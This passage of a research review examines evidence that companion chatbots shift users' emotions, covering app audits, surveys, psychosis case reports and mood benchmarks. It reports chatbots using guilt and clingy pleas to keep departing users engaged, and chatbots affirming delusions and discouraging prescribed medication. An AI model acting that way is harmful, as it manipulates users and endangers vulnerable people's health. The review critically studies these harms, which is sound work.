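Unlike general assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, companion apps sell a relationship with the chatbot, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand.

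Five of the six apps used emotional tactics to delay users who were leaving. PolyBuzz did so in 59 percent of its replies, Talkie in 57 percent, Replika in 31 percent, Character.ai in 26.5 percent and Chai in 13.5 percent. Flourish, the well-being app that Cachia and colleagues tested, never did. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, or described physically holding the user back.

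To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies at random, and people could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
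| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Even the most effective reply added only 82 seconds on average. The researchers describe the largest increase as up to 14 times the engagement, but this is relative to a very low starting point. Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user repeated that they were leaving. Many users did so politely, as though trying not to hurt the chatbot's feelings.

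Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages across all the tactics. Enjoyment and guilt explained neither. These explanations are less certain than the effect itself because they rely on how people rated their feelings afterwards. They resemble the split between liking and wanting, because people continued a conversation they didn't expect to enjoy.

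A company that judged replies by their effect over the next few minutes would therefore favour some that annoy its users, though it might not if it looked further ahead. In a final experiment, the same tactics made participants feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. However, the experiment recorded only what participants said they would do.

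The audit doesn't show that any company designed these replies. On some of the apps, users create the characters, and a clingy character may plead with people because its creator wrote it that way. An app doesn't need to read feelings to use these tactics, since a goodbye triggered the replies and they appeared after only four exchanges. But by making it harder for users to leave, the tactics could help sustain a mood change that would otherwise fade once the conversations stopped.

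### When a companion changes

One way to test whether a person's mood depends on a companion chatbot is to take it away. Researchers can't easily do this to people who are deeply attached, but companies sometimes do it for other reasons. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. Replika's maker then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, and companions that had flirted for months began answering "let's change the subject."

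*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts in Reddit forums about Replika from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from an average of about 23 a day before the update to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by about one point over the same weeks of 2022. The share also fell after another Replika update, so the reaction wasn't just a response to any new feature.

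The timing is strong evidence that the change caused the reaction. It is less clear how well the posts reflect users' moods, because the program that rated them measured tone, and an angry demand for a refund counts as negative even if the writer is otherwise fine. Upset users probably posted more, and people who rarely posted may have joined in, so the averages don't track any one person. De Freitas and colleagues report that the effect lasted nearly a month, but their data end on the last day of February. Without later data, we can't tell when people recovered, and so can't distinguish a brief shock from a lasting change in baseline.

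A survey suggests that users would grieve the loss, not just be annoyed at a worse product. In it, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things for good. On a scale from 0 to 100, they expected to mourn their Replika at 64, a favourite brand at 47 and a pet at 75. But they expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika. The participants came from Replika's official Reddit and Discord communities, so they were probably more attached than most users.

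Losing a general assistant can also cause grief. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, thousands of users protested, and the company brought the old model back. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 of their posts, which found that people mourned the model much as they would a dead friend. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarizes a comparison of the two events, which found that Replika users showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health than GPT-4o users. In both groups, signs of poor mental health were more common among people who described the chatbot as someone they were attached to. Attachment may have made the loss worse, or people with poorer mental health may have become more attached in the first place.

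These events show how users react to a sudden change, which may be more painful than a gradual one. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that users get no closure when a companion disappears, and that no platform has designed a deliberate ending. Among other things, it proposes companions that teach users social skills they can keep after the relationship ends. Replika users also faced something closer to rejection than absence, because the companion was still there and talking.

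Users' distress after losing a companion shows that their feelings had come to depend on it, but not that it had been bad for them, since people also grieve for good friends. Posts from a few weeks on either side of Replika's update can't show whether the app had lowered its users' emotional baselines. To learn that, researchers would need to know how those people felt before they first used it and several months after the update.

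## Surveys over months and reports of individual cases

Surveying the same people every few months lets researchers see how they felt before and after their chatbot use changed. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. Participants chose how they used chatbots, so selection effects are still possible, but the order of events gives some information about cause.

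*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. Each time, participants said how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship, regular social conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26 and 30 percent reported some social use in each survey. Participants also said how emotionally isolated they had felt and completed a broader measure of social connection.

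### Which came first

Selection and an effect of chatbots would both make lonely people heavier users, so a single survey can't tell them apart. With repeated surveys, researchers can fit a pair of equations. In their simplest form, they look like this:

isolation at the next survey = a × isolation now + b × chatbot use now

chatbot use at the next survey = c × chatbot use now + d × isolation now

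If b is positive, heavier users later become more isolated than their present isolation would predict. If d is positive, isolated people later use chatbots more than their present use would predict. If both are positive, isolation and chatbot use may each increase the other. People who are always lonely and always heavy users can distort both b and d, so researchers often compare each person with their own average instead of with other people.

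Folk and Dunn found that isolation, measured with a single question, predicted more social chatbot use four months later, and that more use predicted more isolation. On the broader measure, feeling less connected still predicted more use, but use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

The average frequency of social chatbot use didn't change significantly over the year. It should have risen if isolation and chatbot use strongly reinforced each other in most users, so any such effect is probably weak, or strong in only a few people.

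### Why the two measures might disagree

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that emotional isolation changes more easily than a person's general sense of connection. A subtle effect of chatbots would then appear in the measure of isolation but not in the measure of connection. This is plausible, and the distinction resembles the one between a passing mood and an emotional baseline.

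But measurement error could produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone's real isolation stays constant and chatbots have no effect on it, but more isolated people use chatbots more, with a correlation of 0.3 between real isolation and use. If two answers to the single question correlate at only 0.6, the first equation gives a b of about 0.10 standard deviations instead of zero. With a more reliable questionnaire, whose scores correlate at 0.9, b is only about 0.03.

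The error arises because an isolated person sometimes reports unusually little isolation. Their heavy chatbot use still reflects their real isolation, so when their next answer is more typical, their chatbot use appears to have predicted a rise in isolation. Comparing people with their own averages removes the error in this example, but not when a person's real isolation goes up and down.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, such as breakups and moves. Breakups tended to precede a loss of connection but not an increase in chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the link between chatbot use and loss of connection. Slower changes are harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone whose closest friendship is fading may start talking to a chatbot in the spring and feel isolated by the summer. The chatbot use would appear to come before the isolation, even if the fading friendship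 led to both.

The study is fairly good evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, because both measures supported this. It is weaker evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

### Confiding in a companion

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, looked more closely at how people use companion chatbots. In the study, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, they surveyed 1,131 American adults once. All had used Character.AI for more than a month, and 237 also donated chats containing a total of 464,687 messages.

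Only 11.8 percent chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 percent used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. The researchers therefore identified companionship in three ways and compared each with well-being. They measured well-being by averaging the answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

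| How the researchers identified companionship | Link with well-being | Extra link when people disclosed more |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for use | −0.48 | −0.38 |
| The person's own description | −0.32 | −0.11 (could be chance) |
| Share of donated chats | −0.27 | No estimate |

Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being on all three measures. The result for disclosure (how willing people were to share personal thoughts and feelings with chatbots) was clear on only one. Disclosure was associated with slightly higher well-being among people who used chatbots mainly for other reasons (0.08), but with lower well-being among those who mainly wanted companionship (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Only about 133 people were in the companionship group.

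A single survey can't show that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse," as Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) says it did. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that their data don't establish cause, and that people with lower well-being may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots.

Selection could explain the whole result. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot, and they disclosed more to it. Of the donated conversations with the most disclosure, 60.8 percent were about emotional distress and 18 percent involved suicidal thoughts, so people may have disclosed more because they were already distressed. Three of the six well-being questions are about relationships with other people, so someone who sought a companion because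 they had few friends would tend to score lower even if their mood was normal.

When the researchers accounted for the size of people's social networks, the link between citing companionship as a main reason for using chatbots and well-being was −0.22, with a plausible range that just reached zero. But that model left out how intensely people used chatbots, so network size may explain only part of the weakening from −0.48. None of the models included people's mental health before they started using chatbots, which would be the most useful thing to know.

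More intense use went with higher well-being in the survey answers (0.27), but not among the people who donated chats. This link doesn't show that intense use improves well-being. The intensity score included questions about how emotionally connected people felt to their chatbots, and people who answer those questions cheerfully may also answer the well-being questions cheerfully.

### The same questions a year later

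In *Living with AI Companions*, much of the same team then followed Character.AI users for an average of twelve months. Of 1,182 people, 439 answered the second survey. After controlling for earlier well-being and current use, the researchers found no significant direct link between earlier use and later well-being. The estimate for intensity of use was −0.03, which could easily be due to chance.

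The study's negative findings come from small indirect links (−0.02 to −0.03). People who used companions intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, when intensive users had lower well-being. Those users also spent less time with others in person, which seemed to account for most of the connection.

The researchers interpret this as companions displacing human contact. But they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so the order of these changes, which their interpretation depends on, is unknown. As with the heavy users in the trial by Fang and colleagues, a setback during the study could explain both the chatbot use and the lower well-being.

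Dropout makes the results less certain because less intensive users and people with lower well-being were more likely to return for the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but they couldn't adjust for changes in people who never came back. Of the 439 established users, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether.

### Whether these bonds are attachment or addiction

People can become lonelier without being addicted to a chatbot or attached to it in the psychological sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review, led by the clinical psychologist Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, of twelve studies of robots and chatbots. The review concludes that the studies don't establish either addiction or attachment.

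The reviewers define attachment strictly. An attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. The reviewers say problematic use involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing it despite conflict and harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for reassurance may meet none of these criteria.

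By this standard, the grief Replika users felt after their companions changed is evidence of distress at separation, but not of the other three parts of attachment. Kirk and colleagues found that sadness at parting rose, but this is even weaker evidence of addiction, because their participants talked to the chatbot on a fixed schedule and had little opportunity to lose control.

The review found a lack of proof that such bonds form, which does not rule them out. Its selection of studies is also incomplete. The original search records were lost, so the reviewers had to check and partly rebuild the selection afterwards, and they covered work only up to 2025.

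Other researchers are more willing to use the term addiction. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis (losing touch with reality). Because it is a viewpoint article, it offers a way to think about cases but doesn't fill the gap in evidence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of how researchers use these terms, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

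The dispute matters for treatment, but less for whether chatbots cause lasting emotional shifts, because even an ordinary habit of using one could keep someone's mood low.

### A manic episode with a transcript

Some doctors have published accounts of patients whose illness developed alongside long conversations with a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes the case with the best documentation, a transcript that the patient gave his doctors.

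A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took a large amount of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. Over the next week he slept about five hours in total, became euphoric, and believed that his brain had been perfected. He spent much of that time talking to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o.

He began by asking the chatbot about mushrooms and how to manage anxiety after taking them. As his ideas grew grander, the chatbot mostly went along with them. When he asked whether he had "completed life," it replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment." When he asked about mania, it told him, "You're not broken. You're expanding." It sensibly advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, which his doctors had prescribed for his symptoms, and he refused it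 in the emergency department, citing the chatbot's advice.

The doctors detained him under mental health law. In hospital he accepted olanzapine, and his care plan barred him from using ChatGPT. His sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded over two weeks. He later had a milder relapse of elevated mood, stopped the drug, and still recovered over the following weeks.

Shah and Morrin propose a feedback loop. The chatbot affirmed and elaborated the patient's beliefs, explained away signs of illness, and presented itself as a reliable authority. Each of these could make him more certain and give him more to tell the chatbot, which would then have stronger claims to affirm. The patient gave a similar account, writing that he had started to feel attached and that he ignored advice from family, friends and doctors.

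The transcript shows what the chatbot wrote and in what order, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot made him ill. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause. His lack of sleep could also have contributed. His recovery doesn't identify the cause, because the treatment, the end of the drug use and the ban on ChatGPT came at about the same time.

The patient's refusal of medicine is stronger evidence of influence than the loop of beliefs, because the patient gave the chatbot's advice as a reason for refusing. It also suggests that a chatbot can prolong an emotional state by interfering with whatever would have ended the episode, even if it has little direct effect on mood and doesn't change the person's emotional baseline.

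### Missed doses and lost sleep

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes another case centered on medication, that of a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. After six weeks on an antipsychotic he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called "Noah". According to the report, Noah repeatedly agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

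His doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a pill. He and his doctors also agreed to delete the chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and limit its use to brief supervised tasks, and he joined an in-person support group. His delusions weakened over about three months. Since his stability closely followed the injections, the medicine may explain most of the improvement. That would fit the idea that the chatbot did harm mainly by leading him to miss doses. However, the published account has no transcript, and the doctors acknowledge that he may have had other reasons for skipping them.

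In both cases the patient was already ill, or had already taken the drugs, before the chats that worried the doctors. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a case in which the conversations began well before the crisis. A 13-year-old girl arrived at hospital after a week of confusion and total insomnia. She had delusions of grandeur and was hearing voices. Her parents had found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers and falsely told her that her crush liked her back.

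She later said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to it. Lost sleep may have mattered as much as anything the chatbot wrote. She also had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms, a family history of mood disorder and a probable viral infection, and she regularly drank highly caffeinated energy drinks. Two months later she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, which might have appeared without a chatbot.

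### Claims in court

Lawsuits describe more severe outcomes, but a complaint gives only the plaintiff's account. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* summarizes a lawsuit in San Francisco by a man with bipolar disorder. He alleges that ChatGPT lacked safeguards, drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT stoked an Alabama woman's religious delusions before she died by suicide.

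A court can establish what a chatbot wrote from the chat records, if it sees all of them and not just the passages that help one side. Even complete records would not show how much the conversations contributed to a manic episode, because bipolar disorder produces such episodes in people who have never used a chatbot.

### From single cases to a rate

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes a common course in media reports of "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. A person begins with practical tasks and moves on to personal questions, the chatbot agrees too readily, and the person gradually loses touch with reality. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that this happens when a vulnerable person's pattern of use combines with a chatbot's flattery and false statements. The clinical cases broadly fit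 this account. But journalists and doctors write up striking cases, so their reports leave out people who followed the same path and came to no harm.

A case report can show that an outcome is possible and how it unfolded, but not how common it is or what would have happened otherwise. Even a count of cases doesn't answer these questions. Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes people who were already ill and told the chatbot about it, and people the chatbot helped.

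The estimate implies about 800 million weekly users. If one in 10,000 of them had a first episode of psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 80,000 people, and many of them would probably talk to ChatGPT while ill. Hundreds of alarming transcripts could therefore exist even if chatbots caused no psychosis.

Trials can't exclude the harm either. If chatbots doubled that rate, 80,000 more people would fall ill each year, but researchers would expect only about 0.03 cases in a four-week trial with 2,000 participants, instead of 0.015. They would do better to compare patients' chatbot use in the months before a first episode with that of similar people who stayed well. They would need records from before the first symptoms, because sleeplessness and racing thoughts can themselves lead someone to spend the night talking to a chatbot.

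## Measuring whether a system is shifting its users' emotions

Developers could look for emotional shifts before release by following a simulated user's mood through a long conversation. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test, ETrajEval. GPT-4o plays a person in distress for 40 turns, and another model rates the person's mood at each turn from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). In some conversations, bad news arrives partway through. For example, an exhausted project manager has begun to sound a little more hopeful when a colleague sends a harsh email at turn 21. The chatbot doesn't see the email and has to work out from the user's next message that something has happened. The researchers tested 18 chatbots in 118 situations.

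### Three scores for an emotional path

ETrajEval's average level is the mean of the user's mood over the conversation. Its volatility score, despite the name, is meant to be high when users move up from bad moods and don't fall back from good ones. To define it, Tan and colleagues divide mood into numbered states, from worst to best. If mᵢⱼ is the chance that a user in state i will be in state j after the next turn, then

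volatility score = sum, over every pair with j better than i, of weight × (j − i) × (mᵢⱼ − mⱼᵢ)

The weight makes an improvement count for more when it starts from a worse state. With three states and every weight set to 1, the score is

(m₁₂ − m₂₁) + 2(m₁₃ − m₃₁) + (m₂₃ − m₃₂)

State 1 can add at most 2 to the score and state 2 at most 1, if users always move from them straight to state 3, the best state. Leaving state 3 only lowers the score, so the maximum is 3, when users also stay there. A user who moves at random scores 0.

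A chatbot therefore scores highest by keeping the user in one stable state, whatever happens in the user's life. The test's situations include bereavement, and a chatbot would get full marks if a grieving user became as happy as possible after one reply and stayed that way. A developer who used this score as a reward, as *RLVER* did with a similar one, would be training the chatbot to produce that result.

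Tan and colleagues want stability because they are testing support for people in distress. They consider a chatbot competent if it can consistently improve and steady a user's mood. This goal suits the project manager, who takes every criticism as proof of failure, because a chatbot that lifts the manager's mood only until the next critical email hasn't helped much. The goal makes less sense for someone who talks to a chatbot every day for years, because a healthy person's mood should sometimes fall.

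The score in the experiments also differs from the definition. One conversation contains too few moves to estimate all the chances, so Tan and colleagues calculated the average over all turns of

(1 − previous mood) × (mood now − previous mood)

A user whose mood goes 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 0.67, while one whose mood goes 0, 1, 1, 1 scores 0.33. The first user's drop from 1 to 0 subtracts nothing, and the recovery earns the same points again. Rearranging the formula shows that the score depends only on the first mood, the last mood and the average squared size of the jumps between turns. If two users start and finish at the same level, the one whose mood jumps around more gets the higher score. Over 40 turns, the first and last moods can add at most 0.0125 to the score, while the jumps can add up to 0.5. Tan and colleagues report that chatbots with higher scores brought users back faster after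 bad news. That may be true, since fast recoveries are large jumps, but an unstable mood can also produce a high score.

The third score, the centroid, pairs the average mood before a turn with the average mood after it. The difference between these averages equals the last mood minus the first, divided by the number of turns. It is therefore the same whether mood changes smoothly or erratically between those two points, though Tan and colleagues interpret it as a sign of consistency.

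To rate the user's mood in each message, the model also receives a guess about their previous mood. These guesses drift from negative toward neutral as the conversation goes on, whatever the chatbot does, so they may account for some of the recovery in the results.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose two people each rate their mood six times on a five-point scale. One gives 2, 5, 3, 5, 2, 4 and the other gives 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4. Both average 3.5, but the standard deviations are about 1.26 and 0.5. If a chatbot had turned the first pattern into the second, a developer who tracked only the average would see no change.

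It isn't obvious whether that change would be good. *The relation between short-term emotion dynamics and psychological well-being* (2015) pooled 79 articles covering 11,381 people. People with lower well-being tended to have feelings that varied more (a correlation of −0.18), jumped more from one moment to the next (−0.21) and persisted longer (−0.15). A chatbot that flattened its users' feelings might narrow their range, which is on average a mildly good sign, but also slow their recovery, which is a mildly bad one.

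These correlations are small, and much of the information in the measures overlaps. *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information* (Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues, 2019) compared 16 measures using data from 15 studies and 1,777 people. After accounting for the average and standard deviation of each person's positive and negative feelings, no other measure explained more than an additional 2 percent of the differences in life satisfaction, depressive symptoms or symptoms of borderline personality disorder. Persistence explained at most 3 percent even on its own.

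A developer with a limited budget should therefore start with averages and standard deviations. But these studies compared different people at one time, so they don't show whether a chatbot would harm a particular person by making their low moods last longer.

### Measures for each kind of stability

A test of an adaptive system has to measure baseline, range and persistence separately, as in the DynAffect model that Kuppens, Oravecz and Tuerlinckx proposed in *Feelings Change* (2010). It also has to check whether users' feelings still follow events and what happens when the system is gone.

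| Question | Data needed | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Has the baseline moved? | Ratings at random times away from the chatbot, from before first use until months later | People randomly assigned to wait for access |
| Do setbacks last longer? | Several ratings in the hours and days after a known event | People who face the same event after using a version that doesn't adapt |
| Has the range narrowed? | About five ratings a day for two weeks, before and after months of use | People randomly assigned a version that doesn't adapt |
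| Do feelings still follow events? | The same ratings, with an independent record of events | The same groups, and each person's own earlier reactions |
| What changes without the system? | Ratings before removal, in the first days, weeks later and after its return | Similar users who keep it |

To measure a baseline, researchers should leave out ratings given soon after a conversation. At the average daytime rate that Lücke and colleagues found, about 8 percent of a change in negative affect remains after five hours, so a gap of that length removes most of the immediate effect. This baseline can be misleading for the heaviest users, who may have few gaps that long except at work. A comparison group that waits to start using the chatbot is essential, because people who start in a bad month often feel better later without its help.

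A person's measured emotional range can shrink just because their ratings are near one end of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who averages 3 can have a standard deviation as high as 2, but someone who averages 4.8 can't exceed about 0.87. A chatbot that made a person much happier could therefore appear to have narrowed their emotional range. Researchers can check for this by comparing people with similar averages or by using a scale with more room at the top.

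### How long a setback lasts

Researchers usually estimate how much feelings persist from ratings at random moments, but these ratings reflect both how a person recovers and what happens to them. A week of repeated bad news looks much like slow recovery from one piece of bad news. In *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being*, Koval and colleagues therefore showed everyone the same ten film clips in the same order and asked for 21 ratings along the way. People whose negative feelings persisted more still tended to have lower well-being, even after the researchers controlled for the average and variability of participants' feelings. Researchers could use the same task to compare people who had used different chatbots for several months.

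Persistence is also a noisy measure. *A Longitudinal Examination of Stress, Affect Dynamics, and Alcohol-Related Outcomes* cites a study in which two estimates of how persistent each person's negative affect was, taken a month apart, correlated at only 0.28. At that correlation, an individual's estimate typically changes by about 1.2 standard deviations in a month, so one user's scores before and after using a system are very weak evidence of its effect. A randomized trial would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

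The most extreme cases can disappear from the analysis. In *Emotion dynamics as indicators of maladaptive emotions in patients with cancer*, researchers couldn't calculate persistence for 17.9 percent of patient-symptom combinations because the patient gave the same answer all 70 times. If a chatbot completely flattened a user's feelings, that user would drop out of the average too, and the remaining users would look normal.

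High persistence also gives little warning that symptoms will get worse. In *Early warning signals in psychopathology*, it was associated with more severe symptoms at the time, but for almost all the feelings studied, it didn't predict a later increase in symptoms.

In *Context matters for affective chronometry* (2020), a reply to Dejonckheere and colleagues, Lapate and Heller argue that researchers should measure recovery after a specific event. They cite evidence that depressed and non-depressed people can have similar levels of the stress hormone cortisol before a stressful task, but the depressed group's levels take longer to come down afterwards. They also cite a study of students who did badly in an exam. The students whose low mood lasted for days, rather than those who reacted most strongly at first, tended to have ways of thinking linked to depression.

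Exam results would suit a chatbot trial because the date is known in advance and hundreds of students face the same kind of event. But students may turn to the chatbot after a bad result. They could then recover faster because it comforted them well that evening, even if their ability to recover alone had stayed the same or weakened. Researchers could separate these effects by also measuring how students recover from something mildly upsetting in the laboratory, such as a sad film, with no chatbot available.

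Researchers should also check whether recovery depends on how bad the person feels. The model in *Get Over It! A Multilevel Threshold Autoregressive Model for State-Dependent Affect Regulation* allows persistence to differ between states. A person with two emotional resting points would recover quickly from small dips and get stuck only after a deep one, which a single average for persistence could miss.

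### Whether feelings still follow events

A steady mood is more worrying if good and bad news no longer affect it. Researchers can measure how much an event affects a person's mood by comparing their rating after the event with their previous one. If an adaptive system were insulating users from events in their lives, both good and bad events would change their mood less than before.

Stronger reactions aren't always healthier, though. In *Affective dynamics and emotional reactivity in social anxiety disorder*, people with the disorder became more anxious than others after bad events, and their sadness and anxiety fell more after good ones. According to Liu, Kwok and colleagues (2024) in *Emotional reactivity to daily events in adolescents*, one theory of depression predicts weaker reactions to everything, while others predict stronger reactions to bad events or a larger lift from good ones.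 Researchers should therefore report reactions to good and bad events separately and avoid treating either extreme as the goal.

Self-reported events create another problem, because a person in a low mood may remember an ordinary meeting as a bad one. The chatbot could also change which events occur. Someone who stays in every evening to talk to it will have fewer arguments and fewer pleasant surprises, so their mood may be steady only because little is happening. An independent record, such as exam results or a friend's account, helps correct for biased recall, and counting the events helps show whether the person is having fewer of them.

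### Taking the system away

A withdrawal test can separate several kinds of change that look the same while people are using the system. In the earlier invented example, the lift from mirroring almost disappears within about eight hours. If the baseline had moved, the user's mood would stay near the new level. If the user had come to depend on the chatbot, their mood might fall below the old baseline and climb back over days or weeks. A single survey at the end of the break can't distinguish all of these. If the user's mood returned to its level before the break once they got the chatbot back, that would suggest a resting point that the user and chatbot maintain together.

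The closest existing experiment is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 625 people to give up AI assistants or keep using them, and a browser extension blocked 36 common services for those who gave them up. The people who abstained became less lonely and more sociable. The researchers surveyed participants again two weeks after the experiment ended to check whether the changes had lasted and how much people were using AI again.

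This is better evidence of cause than any survey, but it concerns AI assistants in general. People who can't ask a chatbot for help may ask a colleague instead, whether or not the chatbot responded to their feelings. The researchers also recruited only people who would stop for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most attached users. The browser extension couldn't block phone apps, so participants could still have used chatbots there.

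Studying people who quit chatbots on their own doesn't reliably show whether quitting helped them. Someone may quit because they have made a new friend, and the friend could explain any improvement. *Living with AI Companions* found that leaving out people who had stopped using chatbots didn't change its main results, but that doesn't measure the effect of quitting.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) measures withdrawal by asking users whether they could imagine becoming restless or irritable if they were barred from their companion, so it records what they expect to feel. *Frictionless Love* (2026) uses a language model to look for signs of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal, in users' posts. People who quit without difficulty have less reason to post about it, so this method probably overestimates how common withdrawal is.

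### Tests of the chatbot and tests of the user

Most companionship benchmarks measure the chatbot rather than its users. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours and classified each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common in all the models tested. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses interactive conversations in English and Chinese to separate real support from a show of warmth, for example by checking whether a chatbot challenges a user when appropriate. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) gave 32 models a questionnaire about anxiety and avoidance in close relationships, then observed some of them in longer conversations.

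A measure called "stability" may describe the chatbot rather than the user. In *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, Brandt (2025) limited how far a chatbot could copy its user's style and raised stability from 0.542 to 0.878. This score measures how consistent the chatbot's own style is from one turn to the next, so it could rise while the user's mood became less stable.

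Tests like these are inexpensive and repeatable, and they can show how a chatbot responds to emotion, but not whether its replies change people's feelings beyond the moment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, strongly relationship-seeking behaviour had no detectable effect on emotional health after a month, so a high companionship score isn't evidence of harm by itself. To make such a score useful as a warning, researchers would have to show in randomized trials that chatbots with higher scores change their users' emotions more.

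In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of emotional overreliance in users. They define this as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy. After removing pure role-play, they coded 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI, looking for 14 related behaviours. They recorded harm separately, and only when the conversation linked it to the chatbot.

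At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2 percent of conversations, but harm appeared in only 10.5 percent. The first figure is high mainly because the list includes mild behaviours. The most widespread was treating the chatbot as a real companion, which included one user asking about its "life as a spy." Clearer warning signs were rare. Five conversations contained a statement that the user didn't need to talk to other people, and one contained a compulsive return to the chatbot. Just five conversations accounted for 60.7 percent of the messages that contained any of the behaviours.

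Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether open language models could detect these behaviours automatically. At least one set-up worked satisfactorily for 12 of the 14, but none detected compulsive return or not needing other people. There were too few examples of these two to test them properly, yet they are among the behaviours a developer would most want to catch.

The successful detectors would also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. The test sets contained one positive example for every four negative ones, but positive examples are much rarer in real conversations. Emotional deference, which means letting the chatbot decide whether a feeling is justified, appeared in about 0.7 percent of users' messages. A detector that found 93 percent of the cases in the test, with 93 percent of its alarms correct, would roughly match the best one. At the 0.7 percent rate, only about 27 percent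 of its alarms would be correct. The true figure may be higher, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately made half of the negative examples difficult.

A developer could reduce the false alarms by looking for behaviours that recur over weeks, which would also more closely resemble a lasting shift. The donated conversations are poorly suited to testing this. In the wider set of donors, 63 people had records with usable dates, and half of those people had histories covering less than about two and a half hours.

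## Training objectives that avoid the shift

A developer who can measure an emotional shift can try to train a system not to cause one. Some proposals penalize the shift itself, and others change the reward so that causing a shift doesn't increase it. Researchers have tested most of these proposals only on simulated users, and the most detailed one deals with users' tastes rather than their moods.

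### Forecasting a shift and penalizing it

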